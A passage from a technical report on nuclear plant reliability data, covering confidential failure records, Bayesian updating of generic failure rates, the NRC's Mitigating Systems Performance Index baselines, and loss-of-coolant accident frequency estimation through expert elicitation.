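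The owners also found that INL's own sources gave different counts of "spurious operation" events, in which a valve changes position without a real demand. The 2015 dataset had 132 events for air-operated valves and 63 for motor-operated valves, while INL's online database had 67 and 48. Kiper and colleagues wanted to abolish this category and sort the events by their effect. An event that upset the plant would count as an initiating event, one that set off an alarm would count toward unavailability, and one that nobody noticed would count as a failure on demand. This would make it easier to avoid counting the same event in two places in a PRA.

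The NRC replied on August 31, 2021. It agreed with a number of the comments and changed parts of its data program, starting with the 2020 update. It acknowledged that a few issues remained and said it would work on them with the industry according to their importance and the available resources. The 2020 update still separates failures in the first hour from later ones.

### What confidentiality buys and costs

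Under its agreement with INPO, the NRC may publish industry averages based on the equipment records but not an individual plant's failures. Only NRC staff and INPO members can use RADS. The NRC offers the public a reliability calculator, but St. Germain notes that the calculator has no link to INPO's data. Oil and gas companies accept similar limits when they pool their failure records.

The argument for confidentiality is that it makes reports more candid. Plant staff might write less about a maintenance mistake if they expected the report to be published, because the details could help the plant's critics or someone suing its owner. Some utilities report far more than the performance index requires, which fits this argument, but others do not, so confidentiality is not enough to produce full reporting.

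The NRC still receives the confidential records and uses some of the same data to judge each plant's performance, so an operator that wants a good score has a reason to describe a borderline failure as a minor defect. Confidentiality can therefore encourage candor only to the extent that operators fear the public, the courts or other companies more than the NRC.

The drawback is that few people can check the numbers. Anyone can compare the published count of reactor shutdowns with the licensee event reports, but outsiders see only totals for diesel generators. From those totals, they can spot an impossible number of first hours, but they can't tell whether an engineer put an oil leak in the wrong category. The owners could raise that objection because they had access to the records. Some of the discussion was also private. *PWROG Presentation Materials to Support Continued Collaboration*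 (Powell, 2020) provided the NRC with slides for a closed meeting that April.

Companies with a stake in the result therefore do most of the outside checking, since lower failure rates make their plants look safer. The 2020 objections do not show an obvious bias of this kind, because the proposed changes for diesel generators and turbine-driven pumps would both have raised the estimated risk. The owners also review INL's coding of common-cause failures. *Review of CCF Events* (Kiper and Trull, 2020) assessed 17 such failures from 2006 to 2019. Common-cause failures are so rare that reclassifying even one can noticeably change an estimate.

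In March 2020, NRC staff also audited the owners group's collection of data on portable emergency equipment, with help from INL. They compared its methods with those that the NRC and INL had long used for permanently installed equipment.

Most countries have too few common-cause failures to analyze alone, so they also pool their data through the International Common-Cause Data Exchange, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. That agency and the IAEA also run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, through which countries exchange reports of significant events. The reports describe what went wrong and what the plant learned, but they do not include the number of demands or running hours needed to calculate a failure rate.

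## Updating a generic prior with a plant's own data

In the United States, the rules for updating an industry average with a plant's own record come from a joint PRA standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The NRC endorses the 2009 version, RA-Sa-2009. The statistical methods are in NUREG/CR-6823, the NRC's 2003 handbook of parameter estimation.

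Ma reports in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* that the handbook is being revised. Idaho National Laboratory uses the 2003 version as the text for a course on Bayesian estimation. The course covers the simple updating rules described earlier as well as priors that don't fit them.

### From generic source to plant record

Under RA-Sa-2009, the analyst first defines each component, its boundary and what counts as a failure. The analyst then looks for a generic source with matching definitions, and next sorts the plant's components into groups that share a failure rate. The standard forbids including outliers in a group, such as putting a valve that nobody tests with valves that staff operate often.

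The choice of generic group can matter more than the plant's own data. The NRC's 2020 update has one distribution for the rate at which turbine-driven pumps in general stop after the first hour of running, and another for the pumps in auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply backup water to the steam generators. The general distribution is gamma(0.441, 69.5), with a mean of 0.0064 failures per hour, and the auxiliary feedwater distribution is gamma(8.5, 3,300), with a mean of 0.0026.

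Suppose an auxiliary feedwater pump has failed once in 50 hours of such running, which is about the average for one of these pumps over 15 years. Updating the general prior gives 0.0121 failures per hour, and updating the auxiliary feedwater prior gives 0.0028. The gap is now more than fourfold because the general prior is equivalent to less than half a failure, so one new failure raises the estimate a lot.

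The standard also requires the analyst to have a clear basis for separating failures from minor defects when counting. If a component fails several times within a short period because of one uncorrected fault, the analyst counts one failure and one demand. A test counts as a success only for what it demonstrates, so a ten-minute run shows that a generator can start but not that it can run all day.

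The standard treats starts that follow a repair as part of the repair, so they do not count as extra demands. The generic source may have counted them, however, which would make its failure probability slightly too low for comparison with the plant's.

The standard restricts the use of generic data on maintenance unavailability to plants with similar maintenance practices. The NRC's generic distributions for unavailability would often make poor priors because they are normal distributions, which allow negative values. For motor-driven pumps as a whole, the mean is 0.0066 and the standard deviation 0.0091, which implies an almost one-in-four chance that unavailability is negative. This does little harm, since plants rarely need a prior for unavailability.

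### Capability categories and NRC endorsement

The PRA's capability category determines how much of this work an analyst must do. RA-Sa-2009 defines three categories, and the NRC expects Category II for most applications.

| Task | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping components | By type | Also by standby or continuous use, and by service conditions such as clean or untreated water | Also by details such as size, maintenance practices and manufacturer |
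| Estimating failure rates | Generic data, except for unusual features of the plant | Generic and plant data combined for significant events, generic data for the rest | Generic and plant data combined for all events |
| Describing uncertainty | In words, for significant events | As a mean and a range, for significant events | As a mean and a range, for all events |

An event is significant if it contributes to more than 0.5 percent of the core damage frequency, or if making the event certain would more than double that frequency. A generator's failure to start is likely to qualify. In the two-generator model described earlier, blackouts would be about 21 times as frequent if one generator never started.

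Category II allows an analyst to use plant data alone if there is enough of it. Otherwise, the analyst must combine it with generic data through a Bayesian update or an equivalent method. The prior must be noninformative, like the Jeffreys prior, or representative of the variation across the industry.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses RA-Sa-2009, with some exceptions and clarifications, in the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). Owners may use other methods, but if they follow the guide, NRC staff do not need to review the basic PRA in depth and can concentrate on key assumptions and peer reviewers' concerns.

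The peer reviewers are qualified analysts who compare the PRA with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. They are therefore the main check on how a plant has counted its failures and matched them to a generic source. A plant that adds a few years of data using the same method does not need another peer review, because the update counts as maintenance of the PRA. A new method may count as an upgrade, which does require another review.

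When the NRC published the original tables in 2007, it said analysts could update the distributions for a single plant when needed. Its examples included some evaluations of how serious inspection findings were and analyses of events that could have led to core damage.

ASME and the ANS published new editions of the standard in 2022 and 2024, after the NRC issued its guide. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024) describes the 2022 edition as a substantial revision of the previous version, a 2013 addendum. The 2022 edition removed Category III, added a section on newly developed methods, revised the definitions and dropped the part on seismic margin assessment. The 2024 edition expanded two requirements on human reliability and otherwise made only minor edits.

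Analysts had to update every failure rate or group machines by manufacturer only under Category III, which was removed. They still have good reason to consider the manufacturer, because the Worthington generators had three times the expected number of failures.

### Three failures in 400 starts

Suppose a plant's diesel generators have failed to start 3 times in 400 attempts, a rate of 0.0075. That is about eight years of data at the average of 48 starts per reactor-year. The industry prior is again beta(23.8, 10,700), an empirical Bayes distribution with a mean of 0.00222.

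The updating rule adds 3 failures and 397 successes, so the posterior is beta(26.8, 11,097), with a mean of 0.0024. The plant's failure rate is more than three times the industry average, but the estimate rises by only about 9 percent.

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the plant's own rate and the prior mean:

**weight on the plant's record = demands ÷ (demands + *a* + *b*)**

The plant's record has a weight of 400 ÷ 11,124, or 3.6 percent, here. A wide prior with the same mean but *a* = 0.5, beta(0.5, 225), would raise that weight to 64 percent and give a posterior mean of 0.0056. The table shows how each prior responds to different records, with the Jeffreys prior added for comparison.

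| Failures in 400 starts | Industry prior, beta(23.8, 10,700) | Wide prior, beta(0.5, 225) | Jeffreys prior, beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0056 | 0.0087 |

For an ordinary plant, the industry prior is clearly better. A plant with an average true failure probability has a 41 percent chance of no failures in 400 starts, and the wide prior would then give an estimate of 0.0008, little more than a third of the true value. But if a plant's generators fail three times as often as the average, the wide prior will usually give a much more accurate estimate than the industry prior.

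The wide prior also leaves more uncertainty. After three failures, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.0017 to 0.0032 with the industry prior and 0.0017 to 0.011 with the wide one. The plant's observed rate of 0.0075 is far above the first range and well inside the second.

### The effect on the risk estimate

In the two-generator model, raising the probability of failure to start from 0.0022 to 0.0024 makes blackouts about 1 percent more frequent. Raising it to 0.0056 makes them 14 percent more frequent. The effect is small because maintenance and running failures account for most of the probability that a generator is unavailable.

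The choice matters more where starting is the main concern. The probability that both generators independently fail to start is the square of the figure for one, so it is more than five times as high with 0.0056 as with 0.0024. Analysts usually estimate common-cause failures as a fraction of all failures, so the common-cause contribution would be 2.3 times as high.

Both the mean and the width of the distribution affect the result. Analysts normally apply the same uncertain failure probability to identical machines, so if the true value is high for one of two generators, it is high for both. The average probability that both fail to start is therefore about 1 + 1/*a* times the square of the mean. This factor adds 4 percent for the industry prior and triples the figure for a prior with *a* = 0.5.

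The NRC's original 2007 tables used priors with *a* = 0.5 for some components, partly to give plant data more influence in an update. The NRC later dropped these priors because they made the core damage frequency too uncertain. That was reasonable, since the averages mainly serve the NRC's own models, but it was less helpful for plant owners who wanted a prior.

The replacement has the opposite weakness, because it can give a plant's own data very little weight. If the empirical Bayes fit fails or produces an implausibly wide distribution, the table now gives a Jeffreys estimate for the whole industry, which treats all plants as having the same rate. For air-operated valves that fail to open, 50 failures in 165,942 demands give a beta(50.5, 166,000) prior. If one plant updated that prior with 400 demands of its own, its data would have a weight of only about a quarter of 1 percent.

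Such a narrow distribution may mean that the analysis found no differences between plants, or that it found differences too large to be credible. The table does not show which, so the narrow distribution does not prove that plants are alike. The auxiliary feedwater distribution used above is also a Jeffreys estimate, so the lower figure for that pump may be less certain than it appears.

### Checking the prior against the plant's record

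A note to the NRC's table advises users to check that the prior and the plant's data are consistent before updating, citing requirement DA-D4 of the standard and section 6.2.3.5 of the handbook. DA-D4 requires the analyst to confirm that the posterior is reasonable, given the relative weight of the prior and the plant's evidence. One way to do so is to check whether the two conflict.

The handbook's method is to calculate how likely the plant's record would be if the prior were right. The calculation must allow both for chance and for uncertainty about the failure probability itself. For a beta prior, the probability of *x* failures in *n* demands is:

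**P(*x*) = C(*n*, *x*) × B(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*) ÷ B(*a*, *b*)**

C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* demands out of *n*, and B is the beta function, which scales a beta distribution so that its total probability is 1.

With the industry prior and 400 demands, the expected number of failures is about 0.9. The probability of no failures is 42 percent, of one 36 percent, of two 16 percent, and of three or more about 6 percent. Analysts often treat a probability below 5 percent as a warning, so the example, with three failures, narrowly passes. It would not pass with a fourth failure, because the probability of four or more is 1.5 percent.

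The probability of exactly three failures is 4.9 percent under both the industry prior and the wide one, so the check against the plant's record does not show that either is better. Four failures would be 2.3 times as likely under the wide prior.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that a plant is ordinary. A plant whose generators failed three times as often as the average would have about a 28 percent chance of four or more failures in 400 starts, so the check would usually miss it. The check is even worse at identifying an unusually good plant, which would need about 1,440 starts without a failure, or some 30 years of data, to reach the same 5 percent threshold.

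Some ordinary plants will fail the check by chance. An analyst who tests 40 parameters at the 5 percent level could expect up to two false alarms, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the prior is wrong.

### What to do when the check fails

The analyst should start by checking the failure reports and the count of demands. In the example, two of the three failures might have come from a single fault that mechanics did not fix the first time. The standard's counting rule would then reduce the record to two failures, and the probability of two or more failures is 22 percent, which is unremarkable. A plant may also look worse than it is if it has undercounted its starts.

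If the record is correct, the generic source may be a poor match for the plant. The plant may define failure more broadly, for example, or own a make of generator with an unusually bad history. The analyst can then adjust the definitions or look for data on machines more like the plant's.

The plant may also have changed. If it has replaced a faulty part in all its generators, the earlier failures may no longer represent how the generators perform. The standard allows the analyst to exclude old data for such reasons, but requires a justification. The analyst should also exclude the demands from the same period, since keeping the successes while dropping the failures would make the estimate too low.

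If none of this explains the conflict, the generators are probably worse than average. The analyst can switch to a wider prior, or use the Jeffreys prior and rely almost entirely on the plant's data. In the example, the Jeffreys prior would give an estimate of 0.0087.

Choosing a prior after seeing the data can bias the estimate, however. Analysts who widen the prior only when a plant has many failures will overestimate the risk at some ordinary plants that were unlucky. Analysts who look for reasons to discard failures, but never for reasons to add them, will underestimate the risk. An analyst can limit both problems by setting the alternative prior and the threshold for switching to it in advance, and by reporting the result with each prior.

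### Plant failures that are already in the generic data

A Bayesian update assumes that the plant's data are not already in the prior. But the industry averages come from all US plants, so an analyst who updates them with a US plant's record from the same years counts that record twice.

For diesel generators, counting the plant's data twice has little effect. The NRC's industry data contain 136 failures to start in 61,363 demands, from 234 generators. If the invented plant's 3 failures and 400 demands were among them, removing them would lower the industry rate by 1.6 percent. The posterior mean would fall by a similar percentage, far less than it would change with a different choice of prior.

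In a small fleet, the overlap can matter. Suppose a country has four similar plants, each with 400 starts. One has had 3 failures and the other three have had 3 between them. An analyst who assumes a shared rate, builds a prior from all four plants and then updates it with the first plant's record gets 0.0047 failures per start. If the prior comes from only the other three plants, the updated estimate is 0.0041. Counting the first plant's record twice therefore raises the estimate by 17 percent and makes the uncertainty range too narrow. For a plant with a good record, the same mistake would make the estimate too low.

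The extreme case is a generic estimate that comes from one plant. The NRC's table includes an industry distribution for hydro turbine generators, based on 6 failures to start in 6,362 demands by two machines. Both belong to the Keowee hydroelectric station, which supplies emergency power to the Oconee plant. If Oconee's analysts updated that distribution with the same data, the mean would hardly change, but the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th would shrink from 3.8 to 2.6, as if the plant had collected twice as much data.

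Analysts at US plants usually ignore the overlap for common equipment, which is reasonable because it changes the result very little. The simplest way to avoid the overlap is to take the prior and the new data from separate periods. Ma's system study, for example, updated a prior based on data through 2020 with the industry's results for 2024.

Another way is to remove the plant's record before estimating the prior. If the table gives a Jeffreys estimate, the analyst can subtract the plant's counts, because the parameters are the total counts plus a half. Subtraction does not work for an empirical Bayes distribution, so the analyst would have to refit it without the plant, which requires access to the confidential records.

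Analysts in countries with few reactors can avoid the overlap by taking their prior from foreign plants, but those plants may use different equipment, maintenance practices and definitions of failure. These possible differences make the consistency check more important, although with a short local record it will detect only large ones.

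## Baseline failure rates in the Mitigating Systems Performance Index

US regulators also use generic failure rates as a standard for judging plants. The Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) compares each plant's failures and maintenance time with baseline values and estimates how much the difference adds to the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC publishes the result as a color, and plants with poor results get more regulatory attention.

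The rules are in NEI 99-02, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association. The seventh revision (NEI, 2013) applies the index separately to five systems at each reactor: emergency power, high-pressure injection, residual heat removal, the cooling water that supports the other systems, and a system that removes heat soon after a shutdown. In a pressurized water reactor, this last system is the auxiliary feedwater system.

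The NRC tested the index at 20 reactors in 2002 and 2003 and described the results in *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (NUREG-1816, 2005). The index was intended to replace an indicator that measured only how long equipment was out of service and applied mostly the same thresholds at every plant, regardless of how much a system mattered there.

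### How the index works

The index is the sum of two terms, both covering the latest 12 quarters:

**unavailability index = sum of B × (actual unavailability − baseline unavailability)**

**unreliability index = sum of B × (corrected failure probability − baseline failure probability)**

B is the Birnbaum importance, the amount by which the core damage frequency would rise if the equipment went from never failing to always failing. Analysts calculate it from the plant's own PRA. The first sum covers each train, or redundant set of equipment, and the second covers each component and each way it can fail.

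The corrected failure probability combines the plant's count with a prior, using the updating rule described earlier:

**corrected probability = (failures + *a*) ÷ (demands + *a* + *b*)**

For failures while running, the formula is (failures + *a*) ÷ (hours + *b*), multiplied by the mission time. For a diesel generator failing to start, *a* is 0.492 and *b* is 97.9, so the prior's mean equals the baseline, 0.005. Each quarter, the calculation starts again from this prior and uses only the latest three years of data, because the designers assumed that failure rates change over time.

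| Color | Index, in added core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 |
| White | More than 1 and up to 10, or too many failures of one type of component |
| Yellow | More than 10 and up to 100 |
| Red | More than 100 |

The baseline for unavailability has a planned and an unplanned part. The planned part is based on the plant's own maintenance from 2002 to 2004. The plant can raise this part when it adds a maintenance task, so the index does not penalize new preventive work. The unplanned part is usually a fixed industry average.

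The index adds up separate effects, so it underestimates the risk when two components that back each other up deteriorate together. It also leaves some problems to inspectors, such as several components failing at once. NEI calls the index an approximation but does not let anyone dispute a result with a more accurate calculation.

### One more failed start at Braidwood

The pilot results for Braidwood 1 show how far one failure moves the index. The reactor has two diesel generators, with importances of 25.1 and 12.1 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. The index pools their records, so a failure of either one raises the estimated failure probability of both. The NRC calculated that one more failure to start than expected would add 0.19 to the index, about a fifth of the white threshold. This implies that the generators had about 96 starts in three years:

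**(25.1 + 12.1) ÷ (96 + 0.492 + 97.9) = 0.19**

The baseline predicts about half a failure in 96 starts, so a record with no failures would lower the index by 0.09. If everything else matched the baseline, six failures to start would turn the system white. One extra failure raises the index as much as about 250 extra hours of maintenance on the more important generator over three years.

That calculation left out common-cause failures. The later rules account for them by multiplying the importance, and the generic multiplier for Braidwood's generators is 3. With the pilot's importances, one extra failure would then add 0.57, and three failures would be enough to reach white.

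### Which years the baseline represents

NRC policy treats the industry's performance from 1995 to 1997 as acceptable, so the baseline was supposed to represent those years. But the NRC found that the rates in the draft guideline came from the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, when components failed two to four times as often. At the draft rates, the pilot plants would have had about 177 failures between mid-1999 and mid-2002, but they had 72. With baseline rates that high, even a fairly poor plant could have looked good.

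Data for 1995 to 1997 were incomplete, so the NRC recommended rates from 1999 to 2001 instead. These rates predicted 83.5 failures at the pilot plants, much closer to the actual number. The 2013 guideline uses the same 1999 to 2001 rates as its baseline.

The substitution may have made the standard slightly stricter. Two sets of trend data suggested that failure rates were 18 and 25 percent higher in 1996 than in 2000, although nearly all the individual trends could have been due to chance. The NRC argued that the new baseline already made up for most of this difference, because it was 16 percent above the pilot plants' record. This is weak evidence, since that 16 percent is the gap between 83.5 expected failures and 72 actual ones, which could easily be due to chance too. A better argument is that the NRC also ran the pilot with rates extrapolated back to 1996, and the colors hardly changed.

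### Why the prior is weak

The index uses a constrained noninformative prior, which has the industry average as its mean but is otherwise as vague as possible. For diesel generator starts, this prior carries about as much weight as data from 98 demands, compared with 10,700 for the recent industry prior described earlier.

The table compares this prior with two alternatives for Braidwood's generators, using 96 starts and the common-cause multiplier. It assumes that everything except failures to start matches the baseline.

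| Method | Failures needed for white | Chance of white at the baseline rate | Chance at three times the baseline rate | Chance at five times the baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant's record alone | 2 | 8% | 42% | 70% |
| The index's prior | 3 | 1% | 18% | 43% |
| Same mean, but as strong as the recent industry prior | Impossible in 96 starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a strong prior, the system would stay green even if the generators failed every time. Using the plant's record alone would detect more bad plants, but about one ordinary plant in 12 would turn white by chance. The index's prior cuts these false alarms to about one in 80, but it misses most plants whose generators fail to start three times as often as the baseline.

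The NRC also considered a mixture prior, which combines distributions. It could make the estimate less sensitive to a single failure and more sensitive to a large number of them, but it needed extra parameters that the NRC had not yet determined.

### The cap and the failure limit

The prior did not prevent all false alarms. In 17 percent of the pilot systems, or 24 percent with common-cause failures included, at least one type of failure could turn the system white if it happened once more than expected. At Braidwood 1, the index would have risen by 2.3, more than twice the white threshold, if the motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pump had failed to start one more time. One random failure in three years is poor evidence of a problem, so the NRC recommended capping the contribution of the most significant failure in each system at 0.5. The cap does not apply if the index would otherwise be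 above 10, the threshold for yellow.

Other components had the opposite problem. An extra failure of an air-operated valve in Braidwood's high-pressure injection system added only 0.001, so it would have taken more than 900 to reach white. The NRC was concerned that an unexpectedly large number of failures could reflect a wider problem that also affected other systems. It therefore proposed a separate limit for each type of component in a system, which NEI sets at:

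**maximum failures = 4.65 × expected failures + 4.2**

If the baseline rate implies one expected failure in three years, the system is rated white at the ninth failure in that period, regardless of its index value. Components that fail at the baseline rate would reach nine failures only about one time in a million. But even components that fail five times as often would reach nine only about 7 percent of the time, so the limit detects only extreme cases.

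The color can also depend heavily on the plant's PRA. Braidwood 1's auxiliary feedwater system scored 2.3 with the plant's own model, which is white, and 35 with the NRC's standard model, which is yellow. One major difference between the models was whether the operators needed one relief valve or two to cool the core by a backup method. After the NRC changed its model to resolve such differences, the score was 2.6. Across the pilot, the NRC found that major assumptions like this affected the index much more than differences of a factor of two or three in the failure probabilities.

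### A fixed standard in a changing industry

With a fixed baseline, the color of a plant's indicator depends on the plant's own record and PRA. If the baseline followed the industry average, a plant's indicator could turn white because other plants had improved, even if its own equipment was as reliable as before. The standard would also become stricter without anyone deciding that the old level of performance was unacceptable.

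The argument against a fixed baseline is that if the industry improves, a plant can fall far behind its peers and still be rated green. Performance better than the baseline also lowers the index, so a generator that starts reliably can offset one that spends too long in maintenance.

For diesel generators, however, the baseline has not simply become more lenient. The table compares it with recent industry averages from Ma's component study.

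| Diesel generator failure | Index baseline | Recent industry average |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start | 0.005 per demand | 0.00222 per demand |
| Fails in the first hour | 0.003 per demand | 0.00331 per demand |
| Stops after the first hour | 0.0008 per hour | 0.00118 per hour |
| **Any of these in 24 hours** | **0.026** | **0.033** |

The baseline rate for failures to start is more than twice the recent rate, but the baseline rate for failures after the first hour is about a third below the recent rate. An average generator today does worse than the baseline over a 24-hour mission but better over missions shorter than about seven hours, and some plants use shorter missions in the index. Changes in definition may explain part of the difference. For example, the industry and the NRC revised the definitions of diesel generator failures in 2011, and the 2013 guideline counts some fuel pump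 failures as failures to run.

The same comparison would be misleading for pumps. The index counts a pump failure in the first hour of running as a failure on demand, but includes that hour in the running time. In the turbine-driven pump data that the owners group examined, including the first hours in the running time would lower the calculated rate of failures after the first hour from 2.1 to 0.8 per 1,000 hours.

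### How the index may affect reporting

The Braidwood example shows how much a plant could gain by recording a borderline failure as a minor defect. Three failures to start give an index of about 1.4, which is white. Leaving one out lowers it to 0.8, which is green. Overstating the number of starts by 25 percent would lower it only to 1.2. Plants therefore have a much stronger incentive to misreport failures than demands. Omitting such failures would also lower the industry averages used in PRAs.

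Under the guideline, if operators shut down a generator because it is running poorly, the plant must count a failure unless an evaluation shows that the generator would have completed its mission. The plant does this evaluation itself and may use engineering judgment. The plant can also exclude a failure found in a test after maintenance if the maintenance caused it. NEI reasons that such a failure gives little information about how reliable the equipment would have been without the maintenance.

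But some of the rules encourage fuller reporting. A plant must count a fault that would have stopped a component from working, even if staff found it before anyone needed the component. When a worker accidentally trips a machine during maintenance, the plant can leave the event out only if it was immediately obvious, caused no damage and was promptly reported to the control room.

Outside checks make misreporting harder. NRC inspectors can examine a plant's records, and the Idaho National Laboratory's *Independent Review of Mitigating System Performance Indicator Reporting in the EPIX Database* checked whether plants had correctly classified failures as counting toward the index or not. In the pilot, the NRC found that some plants had counted failures or demands more than once. Counting a failure twice makes a plant look worse, so at least some errors may have been careless. However, the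 pilot is a poor test of the incentive to misreport, because the index did not yet determine a plant's official color.

### The oversight revision

NRC staff concluded in *Mitigating Systems Performance Indicators for New Reactor* (2016) that the index would need changes to its scope and formulation to be practical for the Westinghouse AP1000. This design relies on passive safety systems, which need far fewer pumps and generators.

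The NRC has since begun revising the whole Reactor Oversight Process, the inspection and assessment program that includes the index. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required a review, and Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC staff sent their recommendations to the agency's commissioners in June 2025, in the paper SECY-25-0045, and reported to Congress in July.

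The commissioners had not yet approved the main recommendations at the end of September 2025, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The report's section on the oversight process does not mention the index or any change to its baseline.

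## Estimating loss-of-coolant accident frequencies from service data and expert judgment

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a leak from the circuit that carries cooling water through a reactor, in which water escapes faster than the plant's normal make-up pumps can replace it. The LOCAs on record have been small, and most were ruptures of the thin tubes inside steam generators. No large break has occurred in the circuit's pipes, so analysts cannot estimate how often such breaks happen from hundreds of recorded failures, as they can for diesel generators.

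US regulations still require emergency cooling that can cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe, which is about 30 inches across in most pressurized water reactors. If such breaks are rare enough, owners could design for a smaller break and spend the savings on more likely accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a panel of experts to estimate how the frequency of breaks falls as their size increases. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) reports the results.

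Waiting for more data would not help. If 100 reactors ran for 30 years without a large break, the record would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above one per 1,000 reactor-years. To rule out frequencies above one per million reactor-years, the same fleet would have to run for 30,000 years without a large break.

### Updating WASH-1400 with years without a break

WASH-1400 based its pipe-break frequencies mainly on oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for the length of pipe in a nuclear plant. The NRC considers the results too high, because pipelines have looser design and inspection standards and often fail from outside damage, such as being hit by construction equipment.

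Later studies used these estimates as a prior and updated them with the years that had passed without a break. NUREG-1150 did this in the late 1980s. NUREG/CR-5750, the NRC's 1999 study of initiating events, did the same for small breaks and lowered the mean frequency from 0.003 to 0.0004 a year.

The method works less well for large breaks. Suppose the prior is a gamma distribution with *a* = 0.5. For small breaks, a prior with a mean of 0.003 per year is equivalent to 167 years of data, and 2,000 years without a break would cut the mean to 0.00023. For large breaks, a prior with a mean of 0.0003 per year is equivalent to 1,667 years of data, and the same record would only cut the mean to 0.00014. After a very long record without a break, the mean is roughly *a* divided by the number of years, so it depends on the analyst's choice of *a* and can't fall much faster than the record grows.

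### Multiplying leaks by the chance of a rupture

For medium and large breaks, NUREG/CR-5750 used leaks, which are much more common:

**break frequency = leak frequency × probability that a leaking pipe breaks**

The probability came from a formula by two German engineers, Beliczey and Schulz:

**probability of a break = 2.5 ÷ pipe diameter in millimeters**

A leaking pipe 100 mm wide has a 2.5 percent chance of breaking, and one 250 mm wide has a 1 percent chance. For a 750 mm pipe, the formula gives 0.33 percent, but the study used 1 percent for all pipes wider than 250 mm, to be cautious.

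The table compares the resulting means with those from WASH-1400 and from a Swedish study of the Barsebäck-1 reactor.

| Mean breaks per million reactor-years | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400, both reactor types | 3,000 | 800 | 300 |
| NUREG/CR-5750, boiling water reactors | 400 | 26 | 24 |
| NUREG/CR-5750, pressurized water reactors | 400 | 30 | 3.6 |
| Barsebäck-1, a boiling water reactor | – | 34 | 8 |

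For pressurized water reactors, an estimate of 3.6 large breaks per million reactor-years and a 1 percent chance that a leak leads to a rupture imply 360 leaks per million reactor-years. The study covered 3,362 reactor-years in the United States and abroad, so the estimate corresponds to only about one leak.

Boiling water reactors had many more leaks, mainly because of intergranular stress corrosion cracking, in which corrosion and stress together crack the steel along its grain boundaries. Plants had since changed their water chemistry, reinforced welds and replaced pipes, so the study divided the leak rate by 20. Given that division, the published estimate of 24 large breaks per million years implies about 34 leaks in 710 reactor-years. Without it, the estimate would have been 480, which is higher than the WASH-1400 estimate instead of lower. The study supported the factor of 20 with service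 data and engineering estimates.

Beliczey and Schulz developed the rupture formula for fatigue cracks, and it may not hold for corrosion. It also doesn't account for pipes that break without leaking first. An 18-inch feedwater pipe at the Surry 2 reactor ruptured in 1986 because flowing water had corroded it, and hydrogen explosions later burst pipes at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany.

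### The panel and its base cases

NUREG/CR-5750 also put all breaks wider than 6 inches into one category, which was too coarse for choosing a new design limit. The NRC therefore used structured elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from experts. It chose 12 panelists from 55 candidates. The panelists each had at least 25 years of relevant experience and came from manufacturers, a plant owner, consultancies, US national laboratories, and Swedish and German nuclear safety organizations.

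Four of the panelists first estimated break frequencies for five specific cases, which the others could use as reference points. William Galyean and Bengt Lydell used service records. David Harris and Vic Chapman used probabilistic fracture mechanics, which simulates how cracks start and grow in a pipe. The table gives their estimates for breaks that leak more than 100 gallons a minute, after 25 years of operation.

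| Breaks per million reactor-years | Galyean (service data) | Lydell (service data) | Harris (fracture mechanics) | Chapman (fracture mechanics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot leg, the main pipe leaving a pressurized water reactor | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.032 | 0.000018 |
| Surge line, from the hot leg to the pressurizer | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| High-pressure injection line | 2.3 | 16 | 62 | 0.0000067 |
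| Recirculation pipes in a boiling water reactor | 53 | 9.5 | 9,200 | – |
| Feedwater pipes in a boiling water reactor | 4.0 | 2.5 | Under 0.1 | – |

The two fracture-mechanics estimates for the injection line differ by a factor of about nine million. Harris assumed that a sleeve protecting the nozzle from sudden temperature changes had failed, while Chapman assumed it was intact. When Harris repeated the calculation with an intact sleeve, the gap shrank to a factor of about 1,000. The NRC could not explain the remaining difference. For the hot leg, Chapman modeled fatigue but left out stress corrosion.

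The two estimates from service data are much closer to each other, and most panelists who used the base cases relied on them, but they too depend on judgment for large breaks. Galyean started from a record of no breaks in 2,647 reactor-years and used a weak prior to estimate a total frequency of 190 breaks per million reactor-years. He divided this total among the pipes according to their recorded cracks and leaks, then reduced the frequency by a factor of about three for each step up in break size. The largest break, five steps up, is therefore about 300 times less likely than the smallest, and no recorded break directly supports that ratio.

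### What the experts had to estimate

The NRC asked for ratios because it thought experts could compare two pipes more accurately than they could estimate the frequency of an event nobody had seen. Each panelist picked the pipes and other parts most likely to break, chose a base case for each one, and judged how much more or less likely a break was than in the base case. For each ratio, the panelist gave a middle value and lower and upper bounds, with a 5 percent chance that the true ratio lay beyond each bound.

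In an NRC example, a panelist judges that the residual heat removal pipes are 100 times as likely as the hot leg to have a leak above 100 gallons a minute, but only five times as likely to have one above 100,000. Lydell's hot-leg figure is 0.74 breaks per million reactor-years, so the first ratio gives 74 for the residual heat removal pipes. Analysts then added up the panelist's estimates for the chosen pipes and scaled up the total to allow for any left out. If the panelist thought the chosen pipes accounted for 85 percent of the frequency, they divided the total by 0.85.

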